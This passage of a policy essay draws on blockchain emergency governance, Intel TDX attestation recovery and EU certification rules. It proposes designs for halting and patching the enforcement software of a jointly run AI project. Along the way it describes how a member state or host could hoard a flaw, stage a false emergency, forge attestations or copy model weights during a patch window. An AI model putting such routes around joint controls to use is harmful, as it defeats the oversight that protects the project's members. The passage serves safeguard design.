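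Proposal 63 still won, by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but its proposer cancelled it on 6 October. By then Proposal 64, a better repair, was going through the same procedure. It corrected the mistake without making claims fail, and passed by 1,037,107 votes to none. Compound Digest says it took effect on 8 October, while Blockworks says 9 October. Either way, the affected users had been able to claim too much COMP for more than eight days.

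That delay was expensive. The faulty contract held about 280,000 COMP at the start, and a second contract, called the reservoir, had been collecting more. Anyone could call a public function to empty the reservoir into the faulty contract, but nobody had done so for about two months. Rekt's *Compound* describes how Compound's team could only wait for the vote and hope that nobody would notice. On Sunday 3 October somebody called the function, making another 202,472 COMP available.

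Published estimates of the loss range from about $60 million to $160 million, mainly because they count different things. *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021) gives a figure that roughly matches the value of the first 280,000 COMP at that week's price. Bloomberg added the COMP from the reservoir to reach $160 million. Rekt counted $80 million from the first days, $22 million claimed after the refill and $45 million still at risk, for a total of $147 million. By 14 October, users had returned 163,000 COMP, 130,000 remained unclaimed in the protocol and about 200,000 was missing. Tally, a newsletter on this kind of voting, valued the missing COMP at around $60 million, which is the best estimate of the lasting loss. COMP holders bore this loss, and depositors lost nothing.

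Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, asked recipients to return the money, offered them a 10% reward and threatened to report them to the tax authorities, which he later apologised for. About a third of the money at risk was returned. Stolen model weights could not be recovered this way.

### An emergency switch that didn't cover the payments

Compound has an emergency switch, the Pause Guardian. In early 2022 six trusted members of the community controlled it through a multisig, an account that acts only when enough of its holders sign. They could immediately suspend certain functions in any of Compound's markets, but they could not stop users from withdrawing their own money. Restoring a function took a full vote. Somebody who took over the guardian could therefore disrupt the markets for about a week, but could not change Compound's rules.

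None of this helped in September 2021, because the designers had not given anyone the power to pause rewards. A joint AI project could make the same mistake, for example by building a switch that stops new training runs but not the transfer of weights to another site. The exemption for withdrawals protects users from the guardian, but if the flaw were in the withdrawal code, the guardian could not stop an attacker from exploiting it.

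### Seven days for attackers to study the repair

Everybody knew about the Proposal 62 flaw from the first evening. A few months later, Compound had a serious flaw that nobody had exploited and that a public vote might reveal. OpenZeppelin, a security company that Compound had hired, later published a detailed account of what it did.

The flaw affected the market for TrueUSD, a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. TrueUSD had two addresses on the blockchain because an old contract forwarded transfers to a newer one. Compound let anyone call a function that collected tokens users had sent it by accident. The function blocked the collection of a market's own currency, but it checked only for TrueUSD's newer address. An attacker who entered the old address could move all the available TrueUSD from the market to the timelock.

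The attacker would not own those tokens, but Compound's code would calculate each depositor's share as if the tokens no longer existed. The attacker could then buy new shares at a steep discount, at the expense of earlier depositors. The market held about $88 million, and an attack could have roughly halved what those depositors got back. Auditors had approved each contract, but the danger came from how the two worked together. Enforcement software that runs on somebody else's chips could have the same kind of flaw.

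The original plan was a "silent fix" that would have hidden the repair in a larger cleanup of the code. OpenZeppelin thought this was risky because the new code would be public for seven days before it took effect, and a skilled attacker might work out the flaw from the change and exploit it in that time. OpenZeppelin reasoned that the risk grows with how much is visible and how long it stays visible. If there is a 5% chance each day that somebody finds and exploits the flaw, the risk over seven days is about 30%. At 20% a day, it is about 79%. AI models can now compare two versions of a program in minutes, so the daily chance is probably higher than it was in 2022.

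OpenZeppelin considered asking the Pause Guardian to halt the TrueUSD market. That would have protected Compound, but it would also have revealed that something was badly wrong with TrueUSD. As many as 30 other systems used the token, and OpenZeppelin had already found milder versions of the same flaw in some of them. It could instead ask TrueUSD's developers to block the old address. That would fix the problem everywhere without a vote at Compound, but OpenZeppelin would have to explain the whole attack to another organisation.

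It chose to tell the developers and give them 24 hours to commit to a repair, with the halt ready as a fallback. The guardian's signers agreed at noon, US Central Time, on 22 February 2022. The developers heard the details at seven the next morning and installed the patch at about ten that night. The operation took 34 hours, and nobody lost money.

Compound did not have to go through its own voting procedure because somebody else could change a different program. A joint AI project might find similar workarounds, such as a network filter that blocks the message an exploit depends on. These would be useful in an emergency, but they would also let someone change how the system behaves without the members' consent.

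Earlier that month, TrueUSD's team proposed changes to its market on Compound. OpenZeppelin publicly advised voters to wait until it had reviewed them. It did not tell the voters that it also worried the proposal would draw attention to the flawed contract. They rejected the proposal, which was probably the right result. But a member hoarding a flaw could also publicly advise its partners not to touch the code until someone had reviewed it.

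An incident in August 2026 makes OpenZeppelin's fear look reasonable. In April, a researcher had reported a flaw in a software module that Cosmos Labs develops and many blockchains share. The company wrongly concluded that the flaw did not endanger money on live networks, and put a fix in its public code. By 13 August it knew that every blockchain using the module was in danger. Its policy for such cases was to distribute a patch privately, but because the fix had already been public without any known attack, it decided to release the patch publicly without drawing attention to it. It released the patched versions on 19 August, and from 20 to 25 August attackers drained funds from six blockchains, according to The Hacker News' *Cosmos EVM Flaw Exploited After Cosmos Labs Knew Every Blockchain Running It* (2026). The timing suggests that the release helped the attackers, though they could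 have found the flaw independently. Cosmos Labs told operators who could not upgrade at once to halt their blockchains without first holding a vote.

### Solana's private patches

On Solana, a validator's influence depends on its stake, the amount of the network's currency that its owner and supporters have committed to it. The network as a whole is safe from many flaws once validators with two-thirds of the stake have installed the patch. Each operator decides whether to install the new software, without a prior vote, and most of that software comes from a company called Anza.

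In August 2024, Anza had to patch a flaw, reported by a researcher, that could be used to crash Solana validators one by one. Anza's *Agave Network Patch* (2024) explains that publishing the patch would have revealed the flaw, so the company wanted a supermajority to install it as soon as possible after its release. Developers first contacted the operators with the most stake privately, telling them only that a flaw existed and that instructions would follow at a set time. Several well-known people publicly posted a hash of this message, so recipients could check that it was genuine without outsiders learning what it said. The patch went out at 14:00 UTC on 8 August, and more than 67% of the network installed it within six hours.

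The developers used a similar method for a more dangerous flaw in April 2025. Solana offers confidential tokens, which hide how much people transfer. The validators can't see the amounts, so they rely on a zero-knowledge proof that the sums add up. In the basic form of such a proof, the prover fixes some numbers, the checker replies with a random challenge, and the prover answers it. Cheating is practically impossible because the prover has to fix the numbers before seeing the challenge. On a blockchain there is no checker to send a challenge, so the program has to calculate one by hashing everything the prover has fixed. Solana's program left some of the numbers out of the hash, so a forger could look at the challenge first and then choose those numbers to fit. With the false proof, the forger could create unlimited confidential tokens or take them from any account.

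A researcher known as LonelySloth reported this on 16 April, with a working demonstration. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, engineers from three development teams confirmed the flaw and wrote a patch, which three outside security companies reviewed. At about 18:00 UTC on 17 April, the foundation and one of the teams began contacting operators directly. Five hours later the engineers realised that a similar mistake elsewhere in the code needed a second patch. By about 20:00 on 18 April, 26 hours after the first messages, a supermajority had installed the patch. The public announcement came an hour later and the full explanation in May. The foundation knows of no attack that used the flaw.

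Critics, many of them supporters of the rival blockchain Ethereum, worried that if a few organisations could so easily persuade most operators in private to change their software overnight, they might also persuade them to block somebody's payments. Defenders replied that advance publication would have revealed the flaw to attackers. Blockworks' *Solana says zero-knowledge proofs were root of mid-April bug* quotes the investor Mika Honkasalo, who thought Ethereum would have handled the flaw in mostly the same way. The article says no better option for Solana came to mind, but calls contacting operators through a patchwork of messaging platforms a messy way to run emergency updates.

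The defenders have the better argument about this patch, but they do not really answer the worry about power. The public hash proved who had sent a message and that nobody had altered it, but not that the patch did only what its developers claimed. To check that, operators had to read the code themselves, in a hurry, or trust the people who had. Stake has also become concentrated. EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026) cites research by Fidelity that about 20 validator identities hold more than a third of it. This makes an urgent patch easier to arrange, since a few messages reach much of the network, but it also lets those 20 together block a supermajority.

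Public appeals seem to work more slowly. Solana's developers publicly announced an urgent update on 10 January 2026, and a day later more than half of the validators were still running older software, according to BeInCrypto's *Solana Pushes 'Urgent' Fix as Validator Adoption Lags* (2026). That figure counts validators, so it is not directly comparable with the shares of stake in the earlier cases. CryptoSlate reported that, soon afterwards, the Solana Foundation's published conditions for lending stake to validators included running the required versions.

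Anza's *January 2026* (2026) explains that one of the flaws behind the January update was that the software stored the latest vote from each validator without checking that the validator had authorised it. Anyone could send a false vote for a point far in the future, and the software would then ignore the validator's real votes as out of date. If jointly controlled enforcement software had a flaw like this, an attacker could use it to stop the members from approving the patch.

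The developers still release some urgent updates before explaining them. In late November 2026, Anza told operators to install a new version immediately, and Rivas (2026) reported in *Solana News* that the exact technical reason was not yet public.

### June 2025: switching the component off

On 10 June 2025 another researcher reported a second flaw in the same proof-checking program. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program*, the finders' own account, shows that another number was missing from a hash. Adding one line of code would correct the flaw, and the engineers quickly wrote a patch.

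This time the engineers shut the program down rather than rely on the patch, because they had little reason to think this flaw was the last. The program had passed an audit before its first flaw was found, and the reviews in April had missed this one. On 11 June a small group used a multisig to disable confidential transfers, the only feature that depended on the faulty code. Two days later the developers publicly asked validators to install an update that would disable the whole proof-checking program, and it went out of service on 19 June. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on this second flaw reports no known attack.

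The order of these steps removed most of the need for secrecy. Once the feature was off, an attacker who learned about the flaw from the public update could do little with it. The developers no longer had to reach a supermajority before anyone noticed the flaw, and they could take their time repairing it. From 21 August to 23 September, researchers competed for prizes to find more flaws in the code, and Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025) lists none of high or medium severity. The feature returned on 17 June 2026, according to Solana Compass, just over a year after its removal.

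Solana could go without confidential transfers for a year because hardly anyone was using them and almost no money depended on them. Few systems could tolerate losing a feature for that long. On Compound, other businesses depended on the reward claims, and some voters preferred to let the losses continue for a few more days.

The multisig also had more power than Compound's Pause Guardian. Its holders disabled the transfers by installing a new version of the program that handles tokens, and with the same signatures they could presumably have installed different code. A joint AI project that wanted to let a small group stop the system would need to make sure the group could do nothing else to it.

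### Approvers who see the flaw, and approvers who sign blind

Like Solana's operators, governments approving an urgent patch would have to either read it and learn how to attack the system, or trust whoever wrote it and approve it unread. But governments would have more to gain than the operators did from abusing what they learned.

Most of Solana's operators had a financial reason to install the patch and keep quiet, because they own or earn the network's currency, which could lose much of its value if somebody created unlimited tokens. That incentive would be much weaker among states. A state that copied the weights of a very advanced model might gain more from them than it would lose if the project collapsed. The 26 hours that were enough in April could also be far too long for nine governments, since some of them employ specialists who turn patches into exploits.

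Trusted reviewers could partly solve this problem. In April three security companies read the code so that hundreds of operators did not have to. A joint project could ask each member to send one or two engineers to a guarded room, where they would read the patch, tell their government only whether to sign, and stay without phones until every site had installed it. But if the reviewers find a problem, their government will want to know what it is. A hurried review may also miss flaws. The reviewers in April had no reason to hide anything, yet the first patch was incomplete and a related flaw survived until June. A flaw planted on purpose would have been harder to find.

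A longer review therefore makes the patch safer, but it also leaves more time for someone to exploit the flaw if the system keeps running. If the members first disable the affected function, as Solana's developers did in June, they can show the patch to every approver with less risk and give them weeks to study it.

### A halt that few can trigger

A halt needs less trust than a patch because it adds no new rules. If a member demands that its partners suspend exports of the weights until Friday, the worst result is probably a few lost days. So it makes sense to let fewer members order a halt than are needed to approve a patch. As a useful safeguard, Compound's design doesn't let the people who can stop a function restart it.

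A low threshold for ordering a halt also weakens a hoarder's veto. Under the seven-member arrangement described for flexHEG, the AI chip that accepts only jointly approved updates, a member with two allies could block a patch and keep using the flaw. If any two members could halt the flawed function, the hoarder could still block the patch but couldn't use the flaw during the halt.

On a blockchain, changed code takes effect on every honest operator's machine. In the AI project, a host that controls the building might ignore an order to halt the machines or make them appear idle, so the project would need short operating licences or on-site inspectors to enforce the order. The halting code could also be flawed.

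Stopping every chip in a large data centre could waste millions of dollars a day, so members would hesitate to do it over a report that might be wrong. Suspending weight exports for a week might cost almost nothing. The designers should therefore separate the functions early, so that members can stop exports, new training runs or changes to the list of signers without shutting down everything else.

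Members also have to keep the people who can order a halt ready and willing. Compound's multisig has since gained the power to cancel malicious proposals, subject to periodic renewal, and its signers hold practice drills every quarter. In October 2025, however, COMP holders voted by about 734,000 to 644,000 against continuing to pay the signers for another year (cylon and PGov, 2025, *Renewing the Community Multisig*). The vote covered the arrangement and its $126,000 budget, and a separate vote had already extended the power to cancel proposals. Pausing still proved useful when another cryptocurrency business collapsed. Compound froze some borrowing to prevent losses while a slower change to the code went through, according to Sigma Prime.

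The hardest question for states is how to end a halt. Delay helps the member that can exploit the flaw while the system is running, but after a halt it helps whichever member can best do without the project. In a project built to Forethought's plan, that would probably be the United States, which has its own leading AI companies. It could refuse to approve the patch until its partners made concessions on something else, and they would have no access to the shared model in the meantime. An automatic time limit on the halt would remove this leverage, but the flawed function would start running again if the members had not agreed on a patch by then.

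## Arbitrum's Security Council: emergency changes by nine of twelve members

A halt gives the members time, but somebody still has to change the code. On Arbitrum, nine members of the Security Council can do this in an emergency without waiting for a vote. Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum that processes transactions more cheaply and records the results there. Holders of its token, ARB, vote on changes to its software and elect the council's twelve members. The council used its powers twice in the spring of 2026, in April to take stolen money from a thief and in May to block a flaw in the voting system.

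### Six weeks for a vote, no delay for the council

*The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets out both routes. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, governs itself largely through votes that code carries out.) A software change normally takes at least 42 days, compared with seven at Compound. A week-long opinion poll comes first, then three days' notice and two weeks of voting. The change needs more votes for than against, and votes for and abstentions must together total at least 150 million tokens. After the vote, there is an eight-day wait, about a week for Ethereum to confirm the result, and a final three-day wait.

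If nine of the Security Council's twelve members sign, any software change takes effect at once, without the usual vote or waiting periods. The constitution permits this only in "a true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that could seriously compromise a network's integrity, confidentiality or availability. Afterwards, the council must publish a report on what it did and why. The code can count signatures but can't verify that there is an emergency, so that condition depends on the members' honesty. Nine members can also approve routine changes without a vote, but the waiting periods that normally follow the vote still apply.

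Token holders elect six members each year, for terms of about two years. In the last two weeks of an election, later votes count for less, which discourages a rush of votes at the end. Token holders can remove a member early if five-sixths of the votes cast are for removal and enough tokens are used to vote. Nine council members can also expel a colleague and appoint a replacement, who serves until the seat's next election.

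No more than three members should come from the same organisation or group. Blocking a nine-of-twelve decision takes four members, so three colleagues can't veto an emergency change by themselves.

### May 2026: a flaw in the contract that carries out votes

Approved software changes go from Arbitrum to Ethereum through a bridge, a contract that passes messages between the two networks. Another contract, the timelock, holds each change for the final waiting period and then carries it out. The timelock accepts them from the bridge because the bridge has a permission called the proposer role.

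The timelock had inherited a standard function that lets the holder of a permission give it up. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that this function checked whether a request came through the bridge, but not who had originally sent it. Anyone on Arbitrum could therefore have sent a message that made the bridge give up its permission. The timelock would then have rejected every software change the voters approved, though no money was at risk.

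The council had time to act because Arbitrum's messages wait in a queue for about seven days before they reach Ethereum. Arbitrum assumes that its results are correct unless somebody proves fraud during that time. An attacker's message would have been publicly visible in the queue, and the council could have stopped it. Even if the attack had succeeded, the council could have restored the bridge's role. Until it did, token holders could not have carried out a vote to limit the council's powers, because the attack would have blocked that kind of vote too. They would have depended on the council to restore their control over it.

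The foundation notified the council at 00:24 British time on 22 May. The repair was ready to sign at 18:10 on 24 May, and the council had signed and installed it by 18:50. Reviewing the problem and preparing the change took almost all of the 66 hours, while collecting signatures and installing it took only 40 minutes. In October 2025 the council completed another emergency upgrade much faster, in about two hours, after somebody had triggered a bug on a public test network, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025).

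The repair added a single check to the bridge, which now compares each call's hash with the hash of the one dangerous request and rejects the call if they match. The foundation said that such a small change needed no outside audit, and the people who run Arbitrum's computers didn't have to install anything. The foundation left adding the timelock's missing check to a later upgrade. Waiting was probably wise, because the new bridge check had removed most of the urgency, and a mistake in a hurried rewrite of the timelock could have blocked the voters' decisions just as the flaw could.

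The signers also only had to confirm that the new code refused one request and otherwise behaved as before. But Arbitrum's rules did not require the change to be so limited, and the same nine signers could have replaced the bridge with entirely different code.

### April 2026: moving stolen ether without the key

On 18 April 2026 attackers stole tokens worth about $292 million from a bridge belonging to Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency investment service. The bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm messages from other blockchains, and the attackers got one false message past it. They then used the tokens as collateral to borrow ether, Ethereum's currency. About 30,766 ether, worth some $71 million, went to an Arbitrum address they controlled. Early findings suggested that the attackers were from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

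Normally, only someone with an address's private key can move its money. Late on 20 April, New York time, the council bypassed this restriction by temporarily replacing Arbitrum's inbox, the contract on Ethereum that receives messages for the network. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the temporary version could send a message in another address's name. The council sent a message in the thief's name that transferred the ether to a frozen address, then restored the original inbox. It did all of this in one indivisible transaction, so users never had to rely on the temporary code.

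The main argument for acting was that the thief could have moved the ether at any moment, so a 42-day vote would have been too slow. The council also had information from law enforcement about the thief's identity, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). It left voters to decide who should get the money. Only a further vote is supposed to release the ether, though the council could presumably move it again in the same way.

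Several people who replied to the foundation's notice welcomed the rescue but objected that nobody had published rules for using this power. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the power to act in any address's name could be used for more than recovering stolen funds. The constitution limits the council to security emergencies, but the April theft is a poor match for the example it gives, because the failure was in Kelp's bridge and Arbitrum's code was working as designed. If a theft from another business counts as an emergency, the members have a great deal of discretion. In its notice, the foundation described the mechanism in detail but did not explain why the theft qualified.

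### Rival claims to the frozen ether

Within two weeks, the council's action had drawn Arbitrum's voters into a lawsuit. Several organisations, including Aave, a lending service the attackers had borrowed from, proposed using the ether to help cover the losses. On 1 May a lawyer for people with unpaid American court judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on the DAO. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* reports his argument that the ether was effectively North Korean state property and should go to his clients. Voters nevertheless approved the plan in a preliminary vote that month, with about 91% of the voting power in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*.

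On 8 May a federal judge in New York allowed the final vote to proceed and protected participants from a charge of violating the notice. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) explains that the restraint would still apply after the ether moved to Aave's American company, which could not spend it without the court's permission. The preliminary vote had approved a different recipient, an account that needed signatures from three of four organisations. One delegate in the *[Constitutional] AIP* discussion supported the new arrangement but asked for a standing policy on assets the council freezes.

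The council used the power again in late October, after the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It froze about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). A vote on returning them was due to close on 4 December, and the funds could not move for at least 18 days after that. The transfer also depends on agreements to protect council members and others against legal claims.

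ARB tokens carry votes as well as monetary value, and the frozen tokens amounted to almost half of the 150 million needed for a quorum. Nothing suggests that the council wanted to influence a vote, but a council that can move tokens without their owner's key could use an emergency to take votes from its opponents.

The council's members have reason to want legal protection. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) warns that courts may impose duties on people with enough control over a network, and that an innocent owner could have a claim if investigators traced stolen money to the wrong address. It also describes a 2023 case in which the English High Court ordered a company to use a known flaw in its own system to recover stolen assets. A court could similarly order engineers at a joint AI project's data centre to use an emergency power, or even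 a flaw, even if the project's other members objected.

### Councils that can act only on provable errors

L2BEAT, a research group that rates networks like Arbitrum, sets standards for their security councils in *The Stages Framework*. A network can reach Stage 1 only if its council has at least eight members and needs 75% of them to act. L2BEAT counts keys held by the same organisation as one. At Stage 2, the council can step in immediately only when the system itself can prove an error, and users must have at least 30 days to leave before any other unwelcome change.

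L2BEAT gives the example of Polygon zkEVM, a network that requires a mathematical proof of each batch of results. If somebody submits valid proofs of two different results for the same transactions, at least one result must be wrong, and the network enters an emergency mode. The conflicting proofs show that something is broken, so nobody has to take a council member's word for it. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) describes a further limit, under which the council can only choose between the conflicting results.

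These rules would make a false emergency much harder to stage, but they would have allowed neither the April action nor the May one. In April, Arbitrum's code had made no error. In May, the dangerous message would have been valid under the existing rules, so two proof systems would have given the same result. A repair delayed by 30 days would have come too late, because an attacker needed only about seven.

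Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also estimates when a council does more good than harm. In his model, each member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", which means that the member signs what is wrong and doesn't sign what is right. If any four of seven members have full control, the system fails 0.27% of the time. If six of eight can overrule the proof system, the system fails when at least six members are broken, or when the proof system is wrong and at least three members are broken. The chance that at least six are broken is about 0.002%, and the chance that at least three are broken is 3.8%. With no council, the system fails whenever the proof system does.

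These figures imply that the six-of-eight council beats full control once the proof system's chance of failure is below about 7%. Having no council is best only when that chance is below about one in 41,000. New enforcement software is unlikely to be that reliable, so a joint project would probably be wrong to start without emergency powers. L2BEAT also warns in *The Stages Framework* (2025), its longer explanation of the ratings, that a network can meet the Stage 2 rules and still be very unsafe because its code is bad.

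The May repair suggests a different limit. The enforcement software could keep a list of forbidden requests that the emergency group can add to, without letting the group permit anything new. With this limit, Arbitrum's council could have blocked the dangerous message in May but could not have sent a message in the thief's name in April. In an AI project, the group could quickly block a malformed request that would release the weights, but could not authorise a release. The list would not help with flaws that need new code. A coalition could also use it to block a partner's legitimate requests, so each entry should expire after a few weeks unless the members renew it.

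### When emergency powers and emergency changes run out

An expiry date can remove a power without the consent of the people who hold it. The council of ENS, a service that gives readable names to Ethereum addresses, can cancel approved proposals but cannot make its own, according to ENS's *Security Council*. After two years, anyone can remove this power. ENS acknowledges that until then, somebody who took over the whole council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council.

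L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes how Scroll, another network built on Ethereum, let a small group pause it indefinitely. Restarting it would have required a majority of Scroll's council, so a blocking minority could have kept it paused. Scroll solved this by letting a minority of the council restart the network. As an alternative, L2BEAT suggests a pause that ends automatically. It also proposes that a network should remain safe and usable even if its council never acts again.

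An alternative for code changes is to ratify them later. Arbitrum's voters decide what happens to frozen money, but an emergency patch doesn't lapse if they fail to approve it. A joint project could require the members to confirm each patch by the ordinary procedure within, say, 60 days. If an unconfirmed patch were reversed, the flaw would return, and a member that wanted to exploit it would only need enough allies to block the confirmation. Switching off the affected function instead would be safer, though a blocking minority could then keep it off.

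Neither expiry nor ratification can undo what happens while a change is in force. Arbitrum's temporary inbox existed for a single transaction and still moved $71 million. If an emergency change let a host copy the decrypted weights for a few minutes, a vote two months later could not reverse the copying.

### If the council members were states

Arbitrum's council members are individuals, and under its constitution voters should not elect anyone whose conflicts of interest would prevent them from serving the network. A state's delegate is supposed to serve that state and would often need instructions from home. If several ministries had to agree overnight, delegates would struggle to match the 40 minutes of May or the two hours of October 2025. Governments could authorise their delegates in advance to add a forbidden request to the list, but require instructions for any change to the code.

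States in an alliance may also fail together. Buterin notes that real council members are not independent, since they might collude or come under the same pressure. Suppose the nine founders in Forethought's plan formed a council that needed six signatures. If each had an independent 10% chance of being broken in Buterin's sense, the chance that at least four were broken, enough to block an honest repair, would be about 0.8%. The chance that at least six were broken, enough to force through a bad change, would be about one in 15,600. If the Five Eyes countries instead always acted together, with a single 10% chance of being broken, the chance of a blocked repair would rise to about 10%, and the chance of a bad change to about one in 29.

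Counting the Five Eyes as one organisation under L2BEAT's rule raises a similar concern. The council would then have five independent members instead of nine, and the Five Eyes and any one other founder could supply all six signatures. This is harsh on five governments that often disagree, but an emergency rule should probably assume the worst about alliances, since members would have little time to find out whether a shared position was honestly held.

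A joint project would also find it difficult to remove a member. Arbitrum's council can expel a member by nine votes, but few governments would pay for a data centre if their partners could remove them as signers during a crisis. The project should therefore keep changes to the list of signers and to the threshold out of the emergency procedure. Otherwise a patch could change who has to approve the next one, as with flexHEG.

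A false emergency would be easiest to stage if the signers trusted the person who brought the patch. Travers Smith describes how attackers posed as a trading firm to win the trust of people at Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange on Solana. The attackers met them at conferences in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They eventually obtained transactions that Drift's security council had signed in advance, which gave them control of the exchange. On 1 April 2026 they took about $285 million in twelve minutes, and no timelock delayed the transfer of control. A government could win its partners' trust without inventing an identity, and its engineers might already have written much of the code.

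A slower procedure gives outsiders time to compare a change with its description. During the final vote on the Kelp ether, a delegate noticed that the transaction would send 0.05 ether less than the proposal stated. The difference was about $100 in a transfer of about $65 million, and someone replied that it probably covered the transaction fee. Few signers would notice such a small discrepancy in 40 minutes. In a patch to enforcement software, a discrepancy that small could change who has to approve a training run.

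Buterin would let any single council member delay withdrawals for a week or two, but would still require six of eight to overrule the proof system. Under similar rules in a joint project, a government that announced a grave flaw could stop exports of the weights at once, but it would have to explain the flaw before its partners changed any code.

The hardest case would be a flaw in the code that enforces the delay, because a member could then argue, perhaps truthfully, that its partners had no time to study the patch. That code should therefore be as small as possible, and the members should test it more thoroughly than anything else before the project starts.

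## Urgent patches to attested processors and certified products

When Arbitrum's council replaced a contract, everyone on the network had the new version at once. A processor in a data centre keeps its old software until the operator installs a patch, so people who rely on the machine need a way to check that it has been patched. Intel handles this by changing which attestations count as up to date. Certification can cause another delay if a patched product has to be examined again. Under the EU's certification scheme for security products, examiners can approve a manufacturer's patch procedure in advance so that an urgent fix need not wait for this.

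### How Intel restores trust after a flaw

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a form of confidential computing for cloud data centres, protect a customer's virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) from the company that operates the hardware. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything this protection depends on, from the circuits to the firmware. Its main parts have security version numbers, which appear in the machine's attestation. After fixing a serious flaw, Intel can raise the repaired part's version number and publish signed reference data with the new minimum. Customers compare a machine's attestation with this data to see whether the machine has the fix. Intel calls this procedure TCB recovery.

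Recovery 21 began with a five-month review in 2025, in which Google engineers examined TDX with Intel's help. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, describe five vulnerabilities, the worst of which let an operator take over a protected virtual machine completely. They reported the flaws privately, and Intel set public disclosure for February 2026. Cloud companies needed several months to test and install the patch, and customers needed time to change their rules on which attestations to accept. Valamehr (2026) reports in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that Intel had released the patched version to its partners by the time the findings became public.

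Intel (2026) published its advisory on 10 February 2026, and customers could request the new reference data from that date. Everyone else receives older data until 10 February 2027, when recovery 21 becomes the default, according to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*. The review that found the flaws ran from April to September 2025, so an ordinary check will start failing unpatched machines roughly 16 to 22 months after the flaws were discovered. In December 2026, a machine with the fixes from August 2025 but not those from February 2026 still passes the default check as up to date.

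Fortanix, a company that sells confidential-computing software, reports that Intel lengthened the wait from six weeks to six months in March 2024 and to a year that November. Intel explains that marking machines out of date immediately could cut off a large share of a service's users, because their machines would not yet have the patch.

The private notice creates a problem that ordinary software does not have, because TDX exists to protect customers from the operator, but only the operator can install the patch. Operators therefore receive the patch before customers know that anything is wrong, and an operator could work out the flaw from it and use it for months. Swidowski and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws against Google's customers, and a cloud company would risk its whole business by exploiting one. A state that hosts a joint AI project might accept the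 risk to get a copy of the weights.

A later round of patches followed a similar order. On 11 August 2026 Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced further flaws in TDX and reported that Google had already upgraded its servers. An Intel advisory from the same day offered a patch for a flaw that Intel employees had found, but the TCB recovery was still only planned. Until such a recovery begins, Intel's reference data gives customers no reason to reject an unpatched machine.

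### Who decides that a version is too old

Intel decides which version numbers count as current, but a machine it marks as out of date keeps running. Whoever relies on the machine decides whether to keep trusting it. Intel's *Platform TCB* includes a sample rule that accepts an out-of-date machine if its certified version is less than seven months old. Customers can also ask for the newest reference data, take the default, or choose a recovery in between, as the Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*.

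Intel's own checking service applies each new recovery immediately, while a customer using the default data is up to a year behind, so two careful customers can reach opposite conclusions about the same machine on the same day. Fortanix adds that somebody can show a customer older reference data that is still valid. In a joint project, members should not let the host supply the reference data they use to check its machines.

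Intel's central role also means that its mistakes affect everyone who uses the new data. From mid-May 2025, the data for recovery 19 wrongly listed some machines as needing a new BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, when they needed only a lighter update. Intel planned the first corrections for early August, so for nearly three months operators who had installed the lighter update could still fail to get the best result. Age can also disqualify a whole generation of processors. According to Intel, after it stops servicing a product, that product can no longer get a positive result under the newest data once the next recovery takes place. Before that point, Intel may offer extended updates for a fee.

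Research in 2025 also found physical attacks on these processors that a software patch may not stop, and Intel (2025) treats such attacks as outside its protection. The researchers used a genuine Intel key to create false attestations. Intel responded in November 2025 by updating its lists of revoked keys, which each customer must download again. In a regime that relies on attestation, a host with a stolen key could report the patched version while running the flawed one. Members would need guards or inspectors from other countries at the building, as well as a rule about version numbers.

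### Approving the patch procedure before anyone needs it

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as passport chips, payment terminals and devices that protect signing keys. Under the EU's version, the EUCC, an independent laboratory tests the product and a certification body issues the certificate. The manufacturer must promise that everything it sells under the certificate is strictly identical to the certified product.

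That promise complicates urgent repairs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme, gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, and major changes require a new evaluation. Without an exception, a manufacturer that patched a dangerous flaw at once would be shipping a product its certificate did not cover, whereas it could keep a matching certificate for a while by leaving the flaw in place.

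The exception is in an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). A manufacturer can submit its patch procedure along with the product. The laboratory checks that the update mechanism follows the procedure and works as the manufacturer claims, and that the certified part is separate enough from the rest that changes elsewhere cannot weaken it. The certification report includes the result. The manufacturer can then apply three kinds of patch without asking first, provided that it takes a further step within five working days.

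| Kind of patch | Step within five working days | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the certified part | Report it to the certification body | No change |
| Makes a minor change defined in advance | Send it to the laboratory for review | The certification body acts on issuing a new version and updates its report |
| Fixes a confirmed flaw with critical effects on security | Send it to the laboratory for re-evaluation, which can run while customers install the patch | The certification body starts its review after hearing from the laboratory |

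The annex does not specify when the five days start, though presumably they run from the release of the patch. It also sets no deadline for the laboratory to finish, so customers could use a critical patch for a long time before anyone outside the company had fully examined it.

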